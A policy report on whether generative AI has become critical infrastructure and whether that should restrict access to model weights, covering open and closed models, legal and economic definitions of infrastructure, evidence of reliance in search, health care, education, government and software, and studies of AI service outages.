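# Is generative AI becoming critical infrastructure, and should that restrict access to model weights?

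## What do "critical infrastructure" and "restricting model weights" mean?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Most of it uses large language models, which learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to answer questions, summarize documents or write programs. Search engines, hospitals, schools and government offices now use these models. Some people want governments to treat them as critical infrastructure, the category that covers power grids and water systems.

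People use the idea that generative AI is essential to argue both for and against restricting model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Some infer that companies and governments must guard the weights. Others infer that the weights must be open to everyone, so that no company or government can switch the service off. The debate is unresolved, and Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance was pressing US lawmakers on the issue. The disagreement is partly due to "restricting weights" and "infrastructure" each having several meanings, which people on both sides switch between.

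### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

A language model computes its answers through a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts until the answers are roughly what the developer wants. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report that the values of the weights determine how the model behaves. After training, the weights are stored in ordinary files that a computer can copy. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it.

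The developer of a closed model keeps these files on its own machines or a chosen cloud company's. Users type into a web page or have their software send requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the answers. ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as AFP's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026) notes. Because every request passes through machines the developer or its host controls, the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, replace the model with a newer one, or shut it down.

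An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks. A hospital can run it on its own servers without sending patient data to the developer. Users can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new material, to improve how it handles a neglected language or a specialist task. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) estimates costs less than $200.

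An "open-weight" model is less open than an "open source" one, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Nobel and colleagues compare a finished model to a cake, since nobody can work out from a cake every ingredient and how the baker combined them. Someone with the weights but not the training data can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it on a different design, so they still depend on the original developer for the next big improvement. Licenses can add further restrictions. For example, Meta's Llama 3.2 license excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta agreed. Access can also fall between open and closed, as when a developer gives the weights only to vetted researchers.

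A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. It can delete the files from a site such as Hugging Face, where most people look for them, but anyone who has already downloaded them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open release whose signatories include Microsoft and Meta, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. However, most people who run large models rent space in commercial data centers, and NTIA observed that this makes legal tools such as takedown requests more useful against large or heavily used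 models than against small ones. Some control over large-scale use may therefore remain after release.

### Four kinds of restriction

The simplest way to restrict weights is not to publish them. At present this is mostly a commercial and safety decision by the developer, though a law could require it. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, but in July 2026 it joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

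Guarding weights against theft is a separate job for security staff, who limit which employees can reach the files, watch for large outgoing data transfers, and harden the servers. It applies only to weights that the developer means to keep secret. Unlike someone who steals a generator or a pump, a thief who copies weights leaves the owner's model running, so the harm comes from what the thief does with the copy.

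Governments can also limit which countries or people have access to weights, usually through export controls. The United States issued an export rule covering some unpublished weights in January 2025 and withdrew it that May. The rule did not cover published weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on release policy, gives the practical reason that nobody can meaningfully enforce such a control once the files are public. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that China was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

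Limits on access can cover more than weight files. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the country, access to two of its closed models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive treated use of a hosted model as an export, even though customers never receive the weights.

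The last kind of restriction is a ban on using weights that have already been published. Because the file is already public, the state has to act on whoever runs, hosts or buys it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews can't be enforced unless the government can ban models that fail them. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who gives the standard reply that a US ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." So far, Congress has enacted only narrower restrictions, all of which work through the government's own purchasing, Sharma writes. One example is an order to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) still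 found no blanket ban.

Withholding weights, securing them and controlling their export can work only while the files remain secret, while a ban on use is meant for weights that are no longer secret. Someone who says that essential AI calls for "restricted weights" may therefore mean tightening server security at a few companies or forbidding a hospital to run a model it downloaded last year.

### Critical infrastructure in US law

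Congress wrote the main American definition in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, critical infrastructure means "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," on which the country relies so heavily that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or several of these together. Software can qualify because the definition includes virtual systems. The condition about consequences is harder to meet, since even a widely and frequently used system qualifies only if losing it would be debilitating.

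*Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, traces two approaches that officials have based on this text. One, asset protection, means finding the particular facilities and systems whose loss would do the most damage and hardening them. It has roots in the Second World War, when Allied planners looked for the few industrial targets whose destruction would cripple the enemy's economy. They kept struggling to find such targets, partly because the economy as a whole adapted to the damage.

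Their successors at the Department of Homeland Security also had trouble with lists. The department's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered each subway station separately. Congress ordered a stricter process in 2007, and officials later judged each nomination by likely deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effects on national security. By May 2021, a priority list held 1,404 assets, with 88 in the top tier. Even so, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates this work, and others told federal auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use.

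The other approach is to keep functions going when assets fail. Its tools are spare capacity, contingency plans, shared standards and studies of how systems depend on each other. A 2013 presidential directive moved federal policy in this direction, and CISA later drew up 55 "national critical functions", grouped under connect, distribute, manage and supply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the aim is to make any single component less critical. An official taking this approach to an AI service would study how a clinic could keep working when the model is unavailable, whereas the first approach would lead them to look for the data center or weight file that most needs protection.

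American policy has mixed the two from the start. The 2001 act says disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable", which is a goal about service, and calls for a program to keep essential federal functions running under all circumstances. A 2024 memorandum again put more emphasis on identifying critical assets but kept resilience as a goal. CISA's partnerships with industry cover 16 designated sectors. AI is not one of them, though there is a proposal to add it.

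### Infrastructure as a shared input

Economists and law professors use "infrastructure" in another sense, which has little to do with the danger of collapse. The usual source is the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, who set out the theory in an article and then in the book *Infrastructure* (2012). The book sums up infrastructure as "shared means to many ends", as quoted in *Commons and Growth*, Benkler's (2013) review of the book.

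The article has the fuller test. According to Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, a resource is infrastructure if it meets three conditions:

- One person's use need not leave less for others, at least until the resource gets crowded.
- Society wants it mainly for what people go on to produce with it.
- It serves as an input to a wide range of goods and services, including public goods and things that no market sells.

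Roads, telephone networks, lakes, basic research and the internet all meet these conditions. Model weights fit the first condition almost perfectly, since a million people can hold the same file without wearing it out. The computers that run a model are more like a highway, which slows down when too many people use it at once.

Traditional infrastructure of this kind usually comes with open access, meaning that everyone in the community may use it, whoever they are and whatever they want it for. Users may still have to pay, as drivers do with tolls and letter-writers do with stamps, and they may have to follow strict rules, as trucks carrying hazardous cargo do. Frischmann argues for openness on the grounds that infrastructure produces benefits its owner cannot collect. A road brings trade to a whole region, and basic research contributes to inventions that its authors never see. An owner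 free to choose among users will favor profitable uses and may turn away others that are worth more to society. People who borrow the theory tend to omit Frischmann's caveat that even when a resource qualifies as infrastructure, whether to manage it openly depends on the context and on what people produce with it. Benkler, who is sympathetic, adds that open resources without governance risk congestion, pollution and neglect.

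"Open" in this tradition describes the terms on which a company provides a service. Private companies owned most American railroads and telegraph lines, and the law required them to serve everyone without discrimination, but it did not require a telegraph company to hand out its equipment. Publishing weights goes much further, because it gives every user a permanent copy of the model.

### Where the two inferences come from

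The argument that model weights should be guarded because they are essential fits the asset-protection side of the 2001 statute. On this view, the weights are a vital asset that an enemy might attack, and officials should protect them as they already protect dams and power stations.

The argument that AI should be open because it is essential draws mainly on the economists' tradition. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper*, which makes the case for publicly accessible AI, defines infrastructure as shared resources that enable economic and social wellbeing and cites Frischmann for the definition. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has similarly argued that AI will become common infrastructure and therefore has to be open. But advocates of openness also draw on the law's concern with continuity when they worry that someone could switch a service off. According to the letter that Nvidia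 published, reliance on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", or components whose loss stops everything built on them. This argument is about resilience and would hold even if every user already had access on equal terms.

Other scholars doubt that a rule of equal access covers enough. Under the public utility model, the state regulates a private supplier of an essential service. Cohen, a law professor who analyzes generative AI as infrastructure, thinks this model is well suited to questions about who gets access but addresses only some of the problems that such an analysis reveals.

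Something can be infrastructure in one sense but not the other. Basic research is a shared input to countless activities, yet a country could lose access to the journals for a week without debilitating effects. A missile warning system is critical under any reading of the statute, but nobody proposes opening it to everyone. Like basic research, generative AI could easily pass Frischmann's test, since people use it for almost everything, and still fail the legal test, which depends on whether the institutions that use it could still do their essential work in time if it stopped.

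## How far do search, health care, education and government depend on generative AI?

Figures on the spread of generative AI mostly count its users, which does not show what would happen if those users had to stop. Nearly everyone in a ten-story office building takes the elevator, and nearly everyone could use the stairs if it broke down. A hospital of the same height might have as many riders, but its staff need the elevator to move patients in beds.

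Three steps on a scale separate such cases:

- Use means that people turn to a tool when it suits them and could go back to their old methods the same day.
- Reliance means that an institution has organized its work around the tool, through its staffing, schedules or software. Losing it would cause delay and expense, but the essential work would still get done in time.
- Dependence means that the institution cannot do an essential task in time if it loses the tool.

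The meaning of "in time" depends on the task. A clinic can finish today's paperwork tomorrow, but an emergency physician checking a drug dose has only minutes. If the fallback is an older method, someone must still know it and have time to use it. Sometimes the fallback is another AI product. A school that can switch to a rival chatbot within a day does not depend on any single supplier, even if it could not manage without chatbots.

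### Search

Most people come across generative AI through search. Google puts AI Overviews, short generated answers with links, above many of its results, and people also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT directly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, and about four in ten used chatbots to look for information. About a quarter used a chatbot every day. But about half never used one, and roughly seven in ten of those people thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

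OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Fry also said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two services (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*), and the result depends heavily on which prompts the company counts as search-like.

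People still use chatbots as a supplement to other news sources. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

The best evidence on whether people need AI answers comes from an experiment that removed them from Google's search results. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual.

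Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches. On those searches, the control group, which saw Overviews, clicked 0.38 ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 in the group without them, so Overviews reduced these clicks by about 38%. But people without Overviews searched no more often than the control group. At the end, they were just as satisfied with the quality of their results and how easily they had found information, and most had not worked out what the researchers had changed.

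On the scale above, this is fairly light use. The experiment covered everyday searches over two weeks, and someone with a difficult legal or medical question might miss the summaries more. Some people preferred the older format. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many dropped out, and many tried other extensions to avoid the redirection.

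Traditional search results could become a weaker fallback, partly because Google decides whether to keep them. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, concludes from the company's latest results that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are becoming one product. If they do, searchers who distrust a generated answer might have no separate list of links to check.

A list of links is also only as useful as the websites it leads to. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as much as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. It also reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Generative AI cannot have caused all of that loss, because the period begins before ChatGPT and AI Overviews launched. Search Engine Land, using a marketing agency's data for 53 brands,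 also found that Overviews send more traffic to the sites they cite and far less to those they don't. But if enough newsrooms and reference sites close, people who return to ordinary search will find less than they used to.

### Health care

Doctors use AI mainly for paperwork and for looking things up. In January and February 2026, the American Medical Association asked US physicians which of 17 kinds of AI they had incorporated into their practice (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% named at least one, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered.

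The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes was second at 30%, while documenting visits and billing codes, and summarizing charts, were at 28% each. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. Some uses on the list may not involve generative AI. Software that predicts a patient's health risks, for instance, is often of an older kind. Doximity, a company that sells software to doctors, got similar results in its own January survey, in which 35% used AI to search the medical literature and 29% to take notes by voice.

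A hospital is more likely to rely on a tool once it builds the tool into its records system, because the software then shapes how everyone works. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 US acute care hospitals, 31.5% said they had generative AI in their electronic health records, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year (Becker's Hospital Review, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*).

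A later study, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals using Epic, a major supplier of electronic records, had adopted software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. The study excluded hospitals with other records suppliers, so its result doesn't show that adoption doubled between the two studies.

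Clinics could come to rely on AI note-taking software if they booked more patients on the assumption that doctors would spend less time writing. So far the change looks small. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) summarizes a JAMA study of five academic medical centers, which linked the software to a 16-minute reduction in documentation time. Clinicians who used it had 0.49 more visits per week, or about one more every two weeks. With so small an increase, a clinic could probably go back to typing without turning many patients away.

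Patients' dependence on generative AI is harder to judge. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May and found that 29% used AI for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that some do so because they have trouble getting or paying for care, and that about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI* also lists cost among people's reasons, along with convenience.

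Many of those questions probably didn't need a doctor, so the 42% figure doesn't measure dependence. But someone who can't afford an appointment may have no other source of timely advice that responds to their own symptoms. This may be the closest that health care comes to depending on generative AI, and hospitals would have difficulty planning for it because they don't know which of their patients would otherwise have asked a chatbot. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so.

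### Loss of skill

While a tool is working well, the people who would have to take over if it failed can get out of practice, and the fallback can disappear. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It examined colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed the study for other specialists.

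Four centers in Poland introduced AI for detecting growths at the end of 2021, then randomly chose which colonoscopies would use it. To see whether the doctors' own performance had changed, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, according to The Hospitalist. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

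The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterward, when working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. If the colonoscopies are treated as independent, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

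It is less certain that AI caused the fall. After introducing AI, the centers assigned it at random, but they did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The Decoder also notes that the study covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors. One researcher told The Hospitalist that the team had expected such doctors to be less affected. The study cannot show whether beginners would be affected more, or whether the doctors would recover with practice.

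The software looked for growths in video images and was not generative AI, either. Its task had little in common with drafting a discharge letter. The study is still relevant because people who let generative AI do a task could also get out of practice and do it less well when they have to take over. The doctors in Poland could still do colonoscopies without AI, and they kept most of their ability to detect growths. An outage would not have stopped the service, but some patients might have gone home with growths that the same doctors would have spotted a few months earlier, before they got used to the software. A hospital judging whether it has a fallback therefore has to ask how well its staff can do the work unaided, as well as whether they can do it.

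Doctors worry more about AI eroding trainees' skills than their own. In the American Medical Association survey, 28% were strongly concerned about losing their own skills, while 70% were as concerned about current medical students and residents. Among physicians in their first ten years of practice, 35% were strongly concerned about themselves, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years' experience. These are opinions, not measurements of skill, but the worry about trainees makes sense. An experienced doctor who loses a skill may be able to regain it, but a trainee who always has AI help may never learn it.

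### Education

The same problem is more general in education, where teachers often assign work for the practice it gives students. A company that has a chatbot write its reports still gets the reports, but a student who has one write an essay may get a good grade and miss that practice.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of US adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. They also noted that searching for information is one of teenagers' main uses of chatbots. Some education systems now provide chatbots to students. The California State University system announced in February 2025 that it would give ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students, and Estonia began a national program that September to bring chatbots into upper secondary schools.

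A contract of this size guarantees access, but it creates reliance only if teachers build their courses, assignments or grading around the tool. Even then, a short outage would rarely prevent essential teaching, because students would still have their teachers and books, and most could open a rival chatbot. Some students would find it harder to adapt, such as one who uses AI to translate lessons from a language they barely know and has an exam the next morning.

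Generative AI is widely used in most schools and universities, but only particular courses rely on it. The longer-term risk is that students leave unable to write, program or check an argument unaided. Their school would still function if the chatbot failed, but a future employer might have to fall back on staff who had never done the work by hand.

### Government and the military

Some of the strongest claims of dependence are about government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, argues in *The Invisible Backbone* that AI has become "an underlying infrastructure for the United States." As evidence, it cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees used AI applications several times a week or daily. The figures show frequent use, but not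 whether an office would miss a deadline without AI.

Several other examples from Americans for Responsible Innovation are not clearly generative AI. The Department of Transportation, for instance, uses machine learning to predict flight delays, and Customs and Border Protection uses AI to analyze patterns in border crossings. The group also points out that AI-related federal contracts grew by almost 150%, to $675 million, between August 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT came out partway through that period, so much of the money probably went to older kinds of AI.

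Advocates often group predictive and generative AI together outside government as well. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and security teams were using it in the 1990s to scan computer logs for unusual activity. IntuitionLabs cites a federal finding that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their health records in 2024, compared with 31.5% that had generative AI.

A bank could be unable to operate safely without its fraud detector, but that detector is typically a specialized model trained on transaction records. It would keep running whether or not OpenAI or Meta published the weights of a language model. Evidence that society depends on older machine learning therefore does not show that it depends on chatbots, and it supports neither side of the debate over language model weights.

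*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on December 3, argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. But its warning about power and water outages concerns AI-enabled control systems at utilities, which do not necessarily contain a language model.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI of every kind to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. If that happens, an institution could move from reliance to dependence without using AI any more than before. An agency that processes benefit claims with a chatbot can return to the old method while it still has experienced caseworkers, but it may not be able to once they have left. This change would show up in staffing records sooner than in a survey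 of AI use.

The military may be closer to relying on generative AI than most civilian agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation says US forces used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran, and cites press reports that Anthropic's Claude was central to the campaign. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in military planning and budgets. The stated aim is to integrate Maven throughout the military's command and control systems. The CIA says it has used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report.

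People planned strikes and wrote intelligence reports before these tools existed, so a fallback exists in principle. But the older methods were slower, and in a war they may be too slow. Much of the detail is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether commanders could change methods quickly enough. The public evidence supports the claim that militaries rely on these tools, and it is plausible that they depend on them for some tasks.

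### Business and software

Businesses also use generative AI more widely than they build it into their operations. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed US adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Three in ten of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity.

A 2025 MIT study cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation found a much larger gap between trying a tool and adopting it. About 40% of the companies surveyed had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Sixty percent had evaluated a system designed for businesses, but only 5% had put one into production. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 5% figure is probably too low for late 2026. Still, reorganizing a department around a chatbot takes much longer than starting to use one, because the company has to change its software, procedures and staffing.

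Programmers use generative AI more. In another 2025 survey that the group cites, 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that AI writes about 30% of the company's code, and GitHub puts the average share of code written by its Copilot tool at 46%. Programmers can still write code themselves, so losing the tools would normally slow a project rather than end it. But if an urgent security flaw appeared in a large program that AI mostly wrote and no employee knows well, a company might be unable to fix it in time without AI. Hospitals and government offices that run the program would be affected too, even if they had never bought AI tools themselves.

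## What has happened when an AI service failed or was withdrawn?

When a service stops without warning, researchers can compare how its users work during the outage with how they normally work. This tests dependence more directly than counting users, because people lose the tool whether or not it suits them. It also avoids a bias in studies of gradual adoption, where keen or skilled people tend to start first. But most outages are short, and coping for two hours doesn't show that an institution could cope for two weeks.

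### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Financial markets are well suited to studying AI outages because exchanges record the exact time of every trade. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) examined US stock trading when ChatGPT went down. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

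The decline did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information and placed their orders some other way. It was also steeper for companies that had just released news. Lin compared the result with earlier research on power cuts, in which share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a blackout affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. A full ChatGPT outage affects every user at once, so the comparison doesn't show that traders depend more on ChatGPT than on electricity.

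*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines trading by retail investors, people trading on their own account, during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of trades 6.3% lower, than in the same five-minute intervals for the same stock on the previous five trading days. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin Business School, 2025) reports that soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to follow the sentiment that AI finds in company information, but stopped following it during outages.

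It is less clear that the outages harmed the market. Cheng and colleagues think AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. He found that volatility fell by 9% during outages and that trading became slightly cheaper, and argues that ChatGPT pushes people to trade in the same direction by giving many of them similar answers. The exchanges stayed open and investors could still trade. Someone who buys shares two hours later because ChatGPT is down has relied on it, but few would call the delay a failure to do something essential.

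### Software that keeps running

Programs written with AI can keep running during an outage even when their programmers have to stop work. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied existing programs and the development of new ones separately using Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both automated trades and the release of new trading programs. Wu matched these records with a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI, cloud and software providers.

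On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (plausible range 49% to 92%). It was still at 66% two days later but had recovered by the third day. Over the four days, about 15% fewer accounts released programs, though the data are also consistent with almost no loss. The same people released other kinds of software at close to their normal rate, so a general slowdown on the network doesn't explain the drop.

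Meanwhile, programs already in use kept trading. Across all AI outages, trades exploiting price gaps between exchanges ran at 99% of their normal rate. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every twelve seconds, and the winning programs act within milliseconds, which is too fast to query a language model in a distant data center.

One type of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, did decline, to between about a fifth and a half of its usual level in the main comparisons. But such sales come in bursts when prices move, and Wu found no consistent drop that began and ended with the outages, so the cause remains unresolved.

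A hospital could use the same distinction to plan for an outage. Scheduling software that a programmer wrote with Claude's help will still work when Claude is down, but software that relies on Claude to summarize each patient's visit will not.

People can also keep some of the benefit when an AI tool fails. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested the opposite, so whether AI teaches people or lets their skills fade probably depends on the task. A support agent can remember a suggested reply, while a doctor whose software highlights growths may get less practice at searching for them.

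### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. Researchers compared Italian programmers with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization became about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. But only 2.4% of the programmers released anything on an average day, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear fall. Releases soon recovered. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country,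 increased.

The same researchers later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 users and did not confirm the earlier headline result. It found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to contribute code or do other productive work in the first two business days. The early ChatGPT may have made them less productive. The researchers cite a test in which it gave wrong answers to 52% of 517 programming questions, and people shown those answers missed the errors 39% of the time.

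Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The different time spans may partly explain this. A programmer can spend four days finishing work already under way, but over four weeks has to start new things, for which ChatGPT is more useful as a tutor.

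None of these studies shows what would happen if all generative AI disappeared. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the ban, and many people could get around it. The stock market reacted more strongly than the programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during the ban, shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. But share prices reflect expectations, and investors may have feared that the ban would last or spread.

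People had also used ChatGPT for only four months when Italy blocked it. Programmers may now find it much harder to work without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much faster AI makes software developers by having them do some tasks without it. A growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also put people off. METR concluded that the remaining data were unreliable. The developers' reluctance doesn't show that they couldn't work without AI, but a repeat of the Italian ban today would probably have a larger effect than a 6.4% drop.

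### How often services fail, and whether they fail together

Providers usually express reliability as availability, the percentage of time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.5% availability is down for 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours a year. An office could buy a second service as a backup. If it had the same availability and the two services failed independently, both would be down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes a year.

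Measured availability depends on what counts as an outage. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies largely on user complaints, listed 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to September 3, 2026, with total downtime of 22 hours and 29 minutes, or about 99.7% availability. Wu's registry, which draws mainly on companies' own status pages, shows much more disruption. It lists 175 disruptions to OpenAI's services for developers between January 2025 and October 2026. Each lasted between one and 24 hours, and together they lasted 887 hours. If none overlapped, at least part of these services was disrupted about 5.6% of the time. Anthropic's total was similar, at 838 hours. Many of these incidents affected only part of a service, so a company whose software used that part would have noticed, while a person chatting with ChatGPT might not have.

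The 13-minute figure also assumes that the two services fail independently. On November 18, 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, as SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported. The outage also affected the online store platform Shopify and the website of New Jersey's public transportation system.

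Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a routine change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. Cloudflare's machines automatically received the new file, and their traffic software crashed because the file exceeded its limit of 200 entries. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down as well. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked normally after just under six. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on December 5.

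In November, customers couldn't reach the AI companies' models, though the models and their weights played no part in the failure. A customer who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude could have lost access to both at once.

Wu attributes 27% of the disruptions for which AI companies gave a cause to cloud providers that the companies depend on. As a rough calculation, if two services used the same cloud company and it caused 27% of each service's 44 hours of downtime, both would be down together for about 12 hours a year. That is over 50 times longer than if their outages were independent. If the shared cloud caused all 44 hours, the second service would provide no protection. The figure for any real pair is unknown, since 95% of status reports give no cause and different AI companies may use different clouds.

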